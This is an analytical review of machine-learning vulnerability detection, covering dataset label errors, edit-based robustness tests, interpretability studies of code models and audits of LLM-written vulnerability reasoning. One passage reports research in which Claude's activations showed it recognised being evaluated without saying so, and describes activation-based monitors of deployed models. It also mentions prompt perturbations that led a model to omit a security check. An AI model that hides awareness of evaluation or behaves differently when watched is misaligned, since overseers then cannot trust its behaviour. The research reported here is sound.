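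Their check of the labels is stronger evidence. Two security researchers reviewed 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each dataset. Only 39 of those from Big-Vul were the source of a vulnerability, compared with 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. The datasets label a function vulnerable if a security patch changed it. If a developer fixes an overflow by adding a size parameter to one function, the patch must also change every function that calls it, and the datasets label those functions vulnerable too.

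If only 39% of the "vulnerable" labels in Big-Vul as a whole are correct, a perfect detector would match only that share of them, and its F1 score could not exceed 56%. DeepDFA's published F1 score is 96%, so it must have learned something that the mislabelled functions share with the real vulnerabilities, perhaps the kind of code that security patches tend to change.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset built to be more accurate and realistic than earlier ones. According to Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann's *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), 86% to 92% of PrimeVul's labels are accurate, compared with 24% to 60% in earlier datasets, which also contained many duplicates. They also report that the language model StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26% on Big-Vul but 3.09% on PrimeVul.

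A team that tested only on Big-Vul would have thought its detector was useful. But the drop could have several causes, because the two datasets differ in their labels, duplicates and share of vulnerable code. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned models on Big-Vul and tested them on both datasets. If the 3.09% comes from that experiment, part of the drop is due to testing on unfamiliar data.

PrimeVul also provides natural fault-changing edits. It includes pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that share at least 80% of their code (*Learning to Focus*, 2025). A detector that relies on a project's naming style should classify both functions in a pair the same way. Risse and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading detectors were barely better than chance at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

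### Functions without their callers

Even with accurate labels, the task may not be fair. Of the 81 papers on vulnerability detection that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 88% have a model judge each function in isolation. But judging any of the 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample required information from outside the function, most often about another function or the values of the arguments. They could also invent a setting that would make 82 of 90 functions labelled safe vulnerable.

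If every caller of `read_name` rejects packets whose first byte is above 64, nobody can trigger the overflow. The function's text is the same whether or not callers make this check, so a detector given only that text can't determine whether the overflow can be triggered.

Risse and colleagues conclude that the task is ill-defined, which may be too strong. A missing bounds check is still evidence of a vulnerability, and a detector could learn which missing checks usually matter. A human reviewer would reasonably flag `read_name` before reading its callers. The finding still shows that a detector with near-perfect scores on isolated functions probably relies partly on something other than the fault.

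This dependence on callers also complicates the edit test. Adding a bounds check to `read_name` changes the correct verdict only if the callers lack one. The `copy_ten` function avoids this problem because it takes no arguments and contains the whole fault, but the vulnerable functions that Risse and colleagues sampled from real projects were not self-contained.

### Reversing a code change

In just-in-time defect prediction, the model judges a change, so its prediction should depend on which code is old and which is new. For example, replacing `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);` prevents a crash when the pointer `p` is null, and reversing that change brings the crash back.

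In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice what has changed in the code. They collected 3,164 defective changes that developers later reverted and 10,268 clean ones from 22 C and C++ projects. Of 100 defective labels they checked by hand, 92 were correct. They then distorted the information about what had changed and measured the F1 scores of two fine-tuned models, averaged over ten training runs.

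| Distortion | Applied during | CodeBERT: before → after | Qwen2.5-7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark random lines as changed | Training and testing | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Swap the old and new functions half the time | Testing | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
| Reverse the "added" and "deleted" tags | Testing | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Swap the added and deleted blocks half the time | Training and testing | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

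No score rose or fell by more than 0.013. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns and do not capture what a change means.

The models may have learned too little for the distortions to matter. About 24% of the changes are defective, so calling every change defective would give an F1 score of 0.38. CodeBERT's best score is 0.397, and Qwen2.5 never reaches 0.38. Nam and colleagues argue that even a weak model should do clearly worse when the logic of a change is reversed, but this is true only if the model's small advantage came from that logic.

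Two of the distortions also affected training, so the models could have learned to ignore the unreliable markers. Reversing the tags only at test time is a fairer test, and it produced the only statistically significant drop, for Qwen2.5. F1 could also stay constant while many predictions changed, if gains and losses cancelled out. Counting changed predictions, as Das and colleagues did, would have been more informative.

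### Flagging doubtful alerts

A developer with a single alert can't run a large experiment on it. Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UntrustVul*, try to identify bad alerts automatically from the lines that an explainer highlights. Their tool treats a highlighted line as irrelevant if it does not resemble lines from past vulnerabilities and has no data or control dependency leading to a highlighted line that does. The alert's score is

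T = Σ (sᵢ + hᵢ) / (1 + rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the weight of line i in the explanation, rᵢ is the number of dependency steps to the nearest highlighted line that resembles a past vulnerability, and hᵢ is that line's weight. If line i itself resembles a past vulnerability, rᵢ and hᵢ are zero. Irrelevant lines add nothing, and a low T means that the alert is probably untrustworthy.

In one example, a function opens a file without checking whether the file's name is a link to somewhere else. LineVul correctly flagged the function with almost 100% confidence, but only 8% of its attention weight was on the faulty line. That line adds 0.08 to T. The function's first line, which has 13% of the weight and is two steps from the faulty line, adds (0.13 + 0.08) / 3 = 0.07. Four irrelevant lines have 68% of the weight and add nothing to T.

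Tung and colleagues tested the tool on about 115,000 predictions in which four detectors correctly labelled code as vulnerable. By their standard, 64% to 93% of these predictions were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The standard is strict because it requires the overlap between the highlighted lines and the known faulty lines to exceed one half. If an explainer highlights three lines and one of them is the only faulty line, the overlap is one third and the prediction counts as untrustworthy. The highlights came from attention weights and GNNExplainer, so some of these failures may reflect errors in the explainer rather than the detector.

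On Big-Vul, the tool's F1 scores for spotting untrustworthy predictions were 0.82 to 0.91. Flagging every prediction would give 0.78 to 0.96, so these scores are little evidence that the tool can identify the untrustworthy ones. As a better measure, the tool ranked a random untrustworthy prediction as more doubtful than a random trustworthy one 77% to 86% of the time. This ranking would help a team decide which alerts to check first.

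Tung and colleagues also tried a method that classifies a prediction as untrustworthy if it changes when variables are renamed or common function calls are inserted. At best, the method did little better than chance on Big-Vul. A prediction can easily stay the same after renaming even though its explanation highlights the wrong lines, so robustness to renaming is poor evidence that the detector has found the fault.

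### Does retraining help?

Developers could train a detector to ignore the spurious features that explanations reveal. Tung and colleagues inserted the irrelevant lines their tool had found into the training functions as dead code. They then retrained three language models on Big-Vul with a method designed to discourage the use of spurious features, and compared the results with CausalVul, an earlier method that targets only variable names and function calls. The table gives the F1 scores for one of the models, UniXcoder, and the average overlap between its highlighted lines and the faulty ones.

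| Test data | F1: original | F1: CausalVul | F1: UntrustVul | Overlap: original → UntrustVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| MegaVul | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| SARD | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.05 → 0.07 |
| PrimeVul | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.12 → 0.15 |

Tung and colleagues report improvements of up to 321%, from 0.14 to 0.59 on SARD, but CausalVul reached 0.56 there without their tool's findings. The best evidence for using explanations comes from PrimeVul, where all three retrained models beat CausalVul by 0.04 to 0.09. On Big-Vul, the advantage was at most 0.01.

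The retrained models therefore improved, mainly on unfamiliar data, but it is unclear whether they now detect vulnerabilities for better reasons. On SARD, UniXcoder's F1 score quadrupled while the overlap with the faulty lines stayed below 0.1. Risse and colleagues also cite evidence that training a detector to withstand particular behaviour-preserving edits only makes it overfit to those edits. Testing the retrained models on new kinds of edits would show whether they overfit in this way.

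### One reaction, several possible reasons

The newest model in these edit experiments is Qwen2.5-7B, and most of the others are far smaller. The results are good evidence about small detectors fine-tuned on flawed data, but little evidence about frontier models. Agents like those in OpenAI's Linux kernel pipeline can also read a function's callers, which removes much of the problem that Risse and colleagues describe. A fair test of such an agent would apply the edits within a whole project and include some that add or remove a check in a caller.

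A model can respond to a code change without changing its verdict. For example, if a repair lowers the predicted probability of a vulnerability from 0.99 to 0.60, the verdict is still "vulnerable". Experiments that record only the verdict miss this response.

A changed verdict is also ambiguous. Suppose a detector correctly calls `copy_ten` safe after the edit to `alloca(10 * sizeof(int))`. It may have compared the number of bytes reserved with the number written, or it may have learned that `sizeof` inside an allocation usually means safe code. More edits can help distinguish these explanations. `alloca(10 * sizeof(char))` contains `sizeof` but still reserves only 10 bytes, which is too few. On a machine with four-byte integers, `alloca(40)` reserves enough without using `sizeof`. A detector that classifies both correctly is probably not relying on `sizeof`, but it could still be using another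 shortcut that gives the right answers on all the edits tried so far.

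## What can be seen inside language models of code?

Two detectors can give the right verdict on every edited function for different reasons, so some researchers examine the calculations inside a model directly.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which every layer updates. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network of *neurons*, which processes each token separately. Two of the studies below use Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, 26 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 2,304 activations per token.

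### Present or used?

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To test whether a detector's activations contain information about bounds checks, a researcher could record them on functions with and without bounds checks, then train a logistic regression to distinguish the two groups. If the probe works on new functions, the activations contain that information, but the detector may not use it. Suppose a detector computes two numbers, a and b, and only a affects the verdict. If b is 1 when the code has a bounds check and 0 otherwise, a probe can identify the checks perfectly from b, even though setting b to zero would not change the verdict.

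*Ablation* tests whether the model uses a component. The researcher replaces the output of a layer, head or neuron with zero or an average value and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the component affected it. But ablating almost any component can disrupt a network, so the test needs a control, such as ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If the prediction doesn't change, the model may still use the component, because another component may perform the same function.

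A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split activations into parts that a person can interpret, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of *features*, each with a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce a model's activations accurately as a sum of features, with few features active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that neither accuracy nor sparsity guarantees that a feature matches a variable the model uses. Researchers have to test what a feature responds to, then change its strength to see what it does. Cammarata disputes the need for this extra network in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that people can now understand most neurons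 directly, even in very large models.

*Circuit tracing* maps how a model's components influence each other on one input. It replaces each feed-forward network with a sparse imitation, called a *transcoder*, and estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The resulting graph describes the model with transcoders, so claims about the original model must still be tested by intervening on that model.

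Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample for *activation patching*, which copies activations from one input into another. Suppose the detector above has a third number, c, which is always zero in normal use, and its risk score is a − c. A researcher who suspects that the detector uses bounds checks picks a direction that mixes b and c equally, and copies the activation along that direction from a function with a check (b = 1, c = 0) into one without (b = 0, c = 0). The second function now has b = 0.5 and c = 0.5, so its risk score falls by 0.5. The drop comes entirely from c, which doesn't affect the score in normal use, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector uses b.

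### Probes for correct code

Most work that probes language models of code concerns programs the models write themselves. This matters for repair because, if a model's activations showed which of its patches were likely to fail, a reviewer could check those first.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40% of them. A probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the attempt would pass. Its AUC was 0.88, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

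Long prompts tend to describe hard problems, so Di Cicco checked whether the probe was just measuring length. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still reached 0.84, so length explains little of its success.

Problem difficulty could explain much more of the probe's performance. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and a probe that recognised hard ones would predict failure well without any information about a particular mistake. Testing the probe separately on easy, medium and hard problems would help to show whether it relies on difficulty.

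Other studies look for a direction in the activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. The simplest method subtracts the average activations for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones, then scores a new program by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. In earlier work, scores from such directions identified the correct program among four candidates 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. The correct examples used to find the directions were the benchmarks' reference solutions, but language models had written the incorrect ones. The directions may therefore partly separate reference solutions from model-written code.

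Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such differences. They made each incorrect program by introducing one small fault into a correct one, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b`. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use external libraries, the new direction separated these pairs with high accuracy, but it was less accurate at ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs. They also varied the method, the prompt and where they read the activations, across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that no single combination was best. A single general signal for correctness should have been less sensitive to these choices.

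### Probes for secure code

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, probed much larger models, with 30 to 70 billion parameters. They made small changes to prompts and tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. Changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one prompt led DeepSeek-Coder to omit a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder.

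Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not raise its score. The mean AUC was about 0.70. It was 0.75 for flaws in handling untrusted input, such as command injection, and 0.67 for insecure settings, such as a weak encryption key. They suggest that a missing input check changes the structure of a function, which is determined early, whereas an insecure setting depends on one word that is determined only when the model generates it. They propose testing this by probing during generation, when the signal for insecure settings should become stronger if they are right.

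The evidence for this plausible explanation is thin. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, which would make the difference look more statistically significant than it is. The probes' task was also easier than a reader would assume from the AUC. The team altered each token of a prompt in 18 ways and divided the results at random into training and test sets, so different alterations of the same token would usually appear in both. Because nearly every alteration of some tokens changed the outcome, a probe could do well by recognising which token had been altered.

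### The Gemma circuit study

Al Atiiq and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2b detects vulnerabilities. They used the model without further training to classify 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. They conclude that it relies on "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when these heads do not respond.

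They scored each head by how differently it behaved on the vulnerable and safe functions that Gemma classified correctly:

I = (m_vulnerable − m_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vulnerable)

Here m is the head's average maximum attention weight and H is the entropy of its weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out. A negative score means the head's attention is more concentrated on safe code. The five strongest scores were all negative, between −0.41 and −0.49.

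The scores could be the same if the vulnerable functions were simply longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n. If the vulnerable functions were two and a half times as long as the safe ones, that head would score about −0.46 without detecting anything. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no control for length, and their other measurements suggest length did differ. On average, they counted 25,000 to 220,000 active units in each layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Gemma has only 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so these counts must be totals over many tokens, and a longer function has a higher total.

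Length may also explain why two of the results seem to conflict. The counts of active units differed in every layer, with a three- to fivefold gap in the middle layers, which Al Atiiq and colleagues take as a sign that detection mainly happens there. But they found no clear difference in the overall size of the activations in layers 4 to 23. Both results can be true, because the number of active units and the size of the activations are different measures. If the sizes were averaged per token, they would depend much less on length than the total counts do. The lack of a clear difference in size doesn't show that the middle layers are irrelevant, because activations can be equally large but point in different directions.

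### Removing layers and neurons

The causal evidence comes from ablation. Al Atiiq and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its average over the dataset, or set the output of selected neurons or attention heads to zero.

| Removed component | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
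| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The baseline is 100% because the test included only functions that Gemma had already classified correctly. Judging from the percentages, these were about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all of its correct answers, Gemma detected 35% of the 236 vulnerable functions and labeled about a fifth of the whole dataset vulnerable.

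Testing a model only on functions it classified correctly exaggerates the effect of any disruption, because its accuracy can only fall. A program that calls a random fifth of functions vulnerable would have an accuracy of 100% on the functions it happened to get right. If it ran again on those functions, its accuracy would fall to 20% on the vulnerable ones and 80% on the safe ones. Most of the layer ablations also reduced accuracy more on vulnerable functions than on safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues attribute this to a built-in tendency to call code safe, but it could simply reflect how rarely Gemma called anything vulnerable before the ablations.

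With layer 11 removed, Gemma labelled 6% of the vulnerable functions vulnerable and, if every wrong answer on safe code was "vulnerable", 35% of the safe ones. A model that could not distinguish the two groups would label the same share of each vulnerable, so the remaining layers still distinguished them to some extent, but with the labels mostly switched. This result does not fit Al Atiiq and colleagues' description of removing the layer as blinding the model to vulnerabilities.

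Al Atiiq and colleagues report no ablations of randomly chosen layers or neurons. They removed only the four layers they had already singled out, so it is unclear whether removing layer 12 or 20 would do as much damage. They chose the 20 neurons whose average activations differed most between vulnerable and safe functions, and they do not describe testing these neurons on a separate set of functions. Removing 20 random neurons with similar activation levels would have been a simple control. The result shows that the chosen neurons affect the model's prediction, but they might respond to length or something else that differs between vulnerable and safe functions.

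One ablation counts against the main conclusion. It disabled head 2 in layer 0, one of the five supposed safety detectors. If Gemma classifies code as vulnerable when such heads detect no signs of safety, disabling one should make it classify more safe functions as vulnerable. But Gemma still classified 95% of the safe functions correctly and missed 38% of the vulnerable ones it had previously detected. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no ablation of the highest-ranked head, which is in layer 5.

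The claim that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity is based on a single function with a buffer overflow, for which 1,597 of the 9,944 components examined were active.

Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that attackers could fool safety detectors by adding irrelevant checks to vulnerable code. Adding such checks would also be a good way to test their hypothesis. If an inert bounds check activated the heads and changed the verdict, but other dead code of the same length did neither, the added length could not explain the change. Comparing PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions would also keep length nearly constant.

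### Features for right and wrong code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same model as it wrote short Python programs. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that, at the end of the prompt, predicted whether the program would pass its tests. The best predictor of wrong code had an F1 score of 0.821, and the best predictor of correct code had a score of 0.504. They conclude that models represent errors as detectable anomalies but have no comparable representation of correctness.

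The difference disappears when one accounts for how often Gemma fails. Only 29.9% of its programs passed.

| Feature predicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from giving every program this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Correct code | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

Tahimic and Cheng's percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, 272 wrong and 116 correct. If so, the error feature flagged about 381 of the 388 as wrong, so it is hardly the reliable alarm they describe. The feature for correct code did better relative to its baseline. Both features had an AUC of about 0.6, well below Di Cicco's 0.88, although the models and problems differed. A probe on Gemma's original activations would have shown whether the autoencoder helped or lost information.

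Tahimic and Cheng then tested whether features could change the code. They *steered* Gemma by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations as it generated code. The feature they chose was active more often before correct programs than before wrong ones. In one success, steering corrected a function that had returned a count of zero for every character. Overall, steering fixed 11 of the wrong programs (4.04%) but broke 17 of the correct ones (14.66%), so Gemma produced fewer correct programs with steering than without it.

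They propose steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. At the reported threshold, this would barely help, because the feature predicted failure for all but about three of the correct programs.

Their removal experiment is better controlled than the one on Gemma's detection. They edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the steering feature's direction. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed a feature unrelated to correctness. The direction clearly matters, but perhaps for writing code of any kind rather than for correctness. After its removal, Gemma often produced only comments or nothing, and the feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and other formatting. The control feature also came from layer 1 and the steering feature from layer 16, so the difference in layer may have affected the results.

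### From two billion parameters to the frontier

These results provide little evidence about the detectors that companies now use. If the estimate above is right, Gemma-2-2b missed most of the vulnerable functions, and a stronger detector may rely on a different mechanism. The agents that search the Linux kernel also read several files, run tools and write out intermediate steps, so a trace of one prediction covers only a small part of their work. The methods transfer more easily than the findings, but they require access to a model's activations, which is why Sternfeld and colleagues could not include the leading closed models.

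Developers of closed models can examine the insides of their own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues studied Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised it was being evaluated but had not said so in its output.

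Nobody has yet shown that such descriptions can explain a vulnerability verdict. Ideally, a description of the activations at `memcpy` in `read_name` would mention the unchecked length, which a developer could compare with the code. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true or faithful. Even an accurate description shows only that the information is present in the activations. Showing that the verdict depends on it would still require an intervention.

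Individual neurons may also be useful in larger models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes it more plausible that 20 neurons could matter to Gemma's verdicts. Al Atiiq and colleagues could have made a similar comparison.

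The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that more capable models will do more of their thinking without writing it out, so reading their outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move at Google DeepMind during 2025. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

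## Is the reasoning that language models write sound?

A language model that flags a function can also write out its reasons. For `read_name`, an attribution can give `memcpy` a high score, but only a written explanation can convey that the packet controls `len` and that no line compares `len` with 64. Such an explanation can contain many separate claims, such as which call frees memory or which branch runs, any of which can be false.

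Written explanations are also less closely tied to the model's verdict than LIME and SHAP scores, which depend on how the model behaves, because they are just more output from the same model. An explanation can read well and still be wrong about the code or about how the model reached its verdict, so researchers have to test for both errors.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

This function, adapted from an example by Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, removes an entry from a cache:

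```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *c, int k) {
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(c, k);
    if (e == NULL) return;
    cache_remove(c, k);   /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        audit_log("evicted %d: %s", k, e->name);
    }
}
```

The function has a *use-after-free* (CWE-416), meaning it uses memory it has already released. When nothing else refers to the entry, the function frees `e->name` and `e`, then passes `e->name` to `audit_log`. The comment beside `cache_remove` is out of date because that call now only removes the key from an index and frees nothing.

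A language model correctly answered that the function has a use-after-free. But its explanation followed the comment and wrongly stated that `cache_remove` frees `e`, which would put the fault in the next line, where the function reads `e->refs`. A developer who believed this might update the reference count before calling `cache_remove`, and the real fault would remain. The correct repair is to call `audit_log` before the two frees. An *LLM judge*, a second language model that graded the explanation, relied on the same comment and missed the error.

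### An audit of 64 pairs

To find out how common such explanations are, Hu and colleagues gave four models the vulnerable and patched versions of 64 functions with use-after-free bugs. Two security experts checked every response.

| Model | Verdicts correct | Patched functions flagged | Pairs with both versions flagged | Weakness type named correctly | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
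| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | 13% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | 3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | 13% | 34% |

Half of the functions were vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would be right 50% of the time. The first two columns imply that the models flagged between 56% and 69% of the vulnerable functions. They named the right type of weakness in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, so at least three-quarters of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts seem to have been about a different weakness. Matching the type is a coarse test, though, because a model could describe the cause accurately but mislabel it as a race condition.

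Unverifiable claims concern code or conventions outside the text the model received. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged a Linux function safe on the grounds that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. Such a claim may be true, and an agent that could read the callers might confirm it.

Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside facts, such as earlier bug reports, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other models hardly ever cited outside facts. One of the published examples of a wrong claim is doubtful. Claude Sonnet 5 cited CVE-2019-6974, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, when it flagged both the unpatched and patched versions of a Linux function. The entry describes a reference-counting error in that function that leads to a use-after-free, but Hu and colleagues object that it is a reference-counting defect and not a use-after-free.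 The citation still can't justify flagging the patched version.

The paper's headline figure is that about 60% of correct vulnerability verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Hu and colleagues do not show how they calculated it, and the audit's table barely supports it. For Claude Sonnet 5, adding the 34% of responses with unverifiable claims to the roughly 27% with wrong outside facts (61% of 44%) gives 61%, provided that no response had both. The same sum for the other three models is at most 21% to 28%. These percentages also cover all responses, not just those with correct verdicts. The figure may instead come from an automated check, described below, which 64% of correct verdicts failed, but that check was not part of the manual audit. The low rate of correctly named weaknesses is better evidence that the reasoning was often wrong.

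### A record that software can check

Hu and colleagues' tool, VERA, asks the model to write a structured record instead of free prose. It treats each piece of memory as null, allocated or freed. A use-after-free is then an access to freed memory, a double free is a second release of it, and a leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still allocated.

The record lists the relevant pointers and operations, traces each change of state along each path through the function, gives a finding for each type of weakness, and ends with the verdict. For `evict_entry`, the model's record listed `cache_remove` as freeing `e` and left out both real calls to `free`. VERA parses the source code and reports that both calls are missing from the record and that nothing in the code shows `cache_remove` freeing anything.

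VERA checks for eight types of failure, six mostly with fixed rules and two with a language model. To test the checks, Hu and colleagues planted known errors in records written by Claude Sonnet 5. The ranges in the table cover five types of weakness and, for the two checks that use a language model, three models.

| Failure | Example | Main method | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | The record omits a pointer or a call to `free` | Rules | 53–68% |
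| External assumption | It relies on a comment about what a function does | Language model | 20–100% |
| Wrong state change | It marks memory as freed by a call that frees nothing | Rules | 100% |
| Alias error | It marks `p` as freed but not `q`, which points to the same memory | Language model | 17–100% |
| Incomplete trace | It skips a `free` between two steps | Rules | 59–71% |
| Fabricated path | It describes a branch that does not exist | Rules | 100% |
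| Reliance on dead code | It cites an operation inside `if (0)` | Rules | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | It finds a violation but concludes that the code is safe | Mostly rules | 100% |

Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues planted some fabricated paths by making a step refer to a path not declared in the record, which is exactly what the rule checks for. As they describe it, the rule compares the record only with itself, so it would miss a declared path whose condition is wrong. They chose the planted errors to resemble ones that judges had reported in real records, but they report no human check of the errors that VERA found in unaltered records.

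This matters because the paper's comparison with other judges implies that at least 91% of records failed one or more of VERA's rule-based checks. Hu and colleagues suggest that analysts could use VERA to filter out bad reports, but a filter that rejects nine reports in ten leaves few to use. The individual findings are more useful because each one directs the analyst to a specific claim.

The failures were also about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. The record contradicted its own verdict in 64% of correct cases and 59% of incorrect ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons, which is expected when accuracy is close to chance. A model that solved 20% of a balanced set and guessed the rest would be right 60% of the time, and two-thirds of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. Some of the failures may instead be slips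 in filling out the record that did not affect the verdict.

### How much LLM judges miss

Hu and colleagues report that LLM judges missed 87% of the reasoning errors VERA found. This figure depends on VERA's findings being correct. The judges also worked from a different text. VERA checked the structured record, while they read a separate prose explanation, which may not have contained the same errors.

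The 87% figure also seems too high if it counts whole records. The paper reports how often VERA and each of three judge models agreed, and those percentages imply that the judges passed at most 59% to 78% of the records that VERA faulted. The figure may count individual checks instead.

There is stronger evidence that judges are unreliable without a reference answer. Their results depended heavily on the prompt. They first reported incomplete traces in about 10% of the free-prose explanations, but this rose to 76% to 97% of the same explanations when Hu and colleagues told them to check for each of the eight types of failure. The choice of judge mattered too. When three models listed the errors in the same 3,000 records, they reported 152, 422 and 2,205 verdicts that contradicted the reasoning.

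The stale comment in `evict_entry` is an example of a more general weakness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) describes six superficial features of code that can sway LLM judges, including comments implying that an expert wrote the code, comments that misdescribe its task, and variable names replaced with random strings.

### Comparing explanations with the true cause

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, avoided part of this problem by giving the judge the answer. They had GPT-5 write a root cause for each of several thousand known vulnerabilities, based on the patch, the bug report and the developers' discussions. Two experts worked out the causes of 100 vulnerabilities without seeing GPT-5's version and agreed with it every time. The test used the vulnerable and patched versions of those 100 and of 14 others that people had resolved by hand, for a total of 228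 samples.

Ten models judged every sample twice, once with no hint and once after being told which type of weakness to look for. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them are now well behind the frontier. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the true root cause. The explanation did not match in 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). The share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it.

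In one example, a function's call to `strncpy` reads past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the faulty `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer following this explanation would repair the wrong line and might copy the faulty pattern elsewhere.

Verdicts were barely better than guessing, as in the audit by Hu and colleagues. On a balanced set, the verdict was correct in 2,394 of 4,560 answers (52.5%).

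The 30.3% and Hu and colleagues' 60% measure different things. An explanation that identifies the right cause but adds a false remark about another function counts as flawed under the measure behind the 60%, but as sound under the one behind the 30.3%. The tests also used different models and code. Lu and colleagues supplied the functions that call the vulnerable one and the functions it calls, which should reduce the need for assumptions.

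The 30.3% also includes correct "safe" verdicts on patched code, which are easier to justify because they don't have to identify a fault. If half of the correct verdicts were "safe" and the judge accepted all of them, the 725 mismatches would be 61% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The paper doesn't give this split for all the models together, but one result suggests that the mismatch rate on vulnerable code can be very high. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but identified the right cause in fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct alarms were for the wrong reason.

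Models also reasoned less accurately after Lu and colleagues edited 100 small test programs without changing what the programs did. When the models were not given the hint, their average *reasoning F1*, which counts a detected vulnerability only if the model identifies the right cause, fell by 26.7 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% to 23%. The programs came from a public test suite, so the models may have memorised some of the originals.

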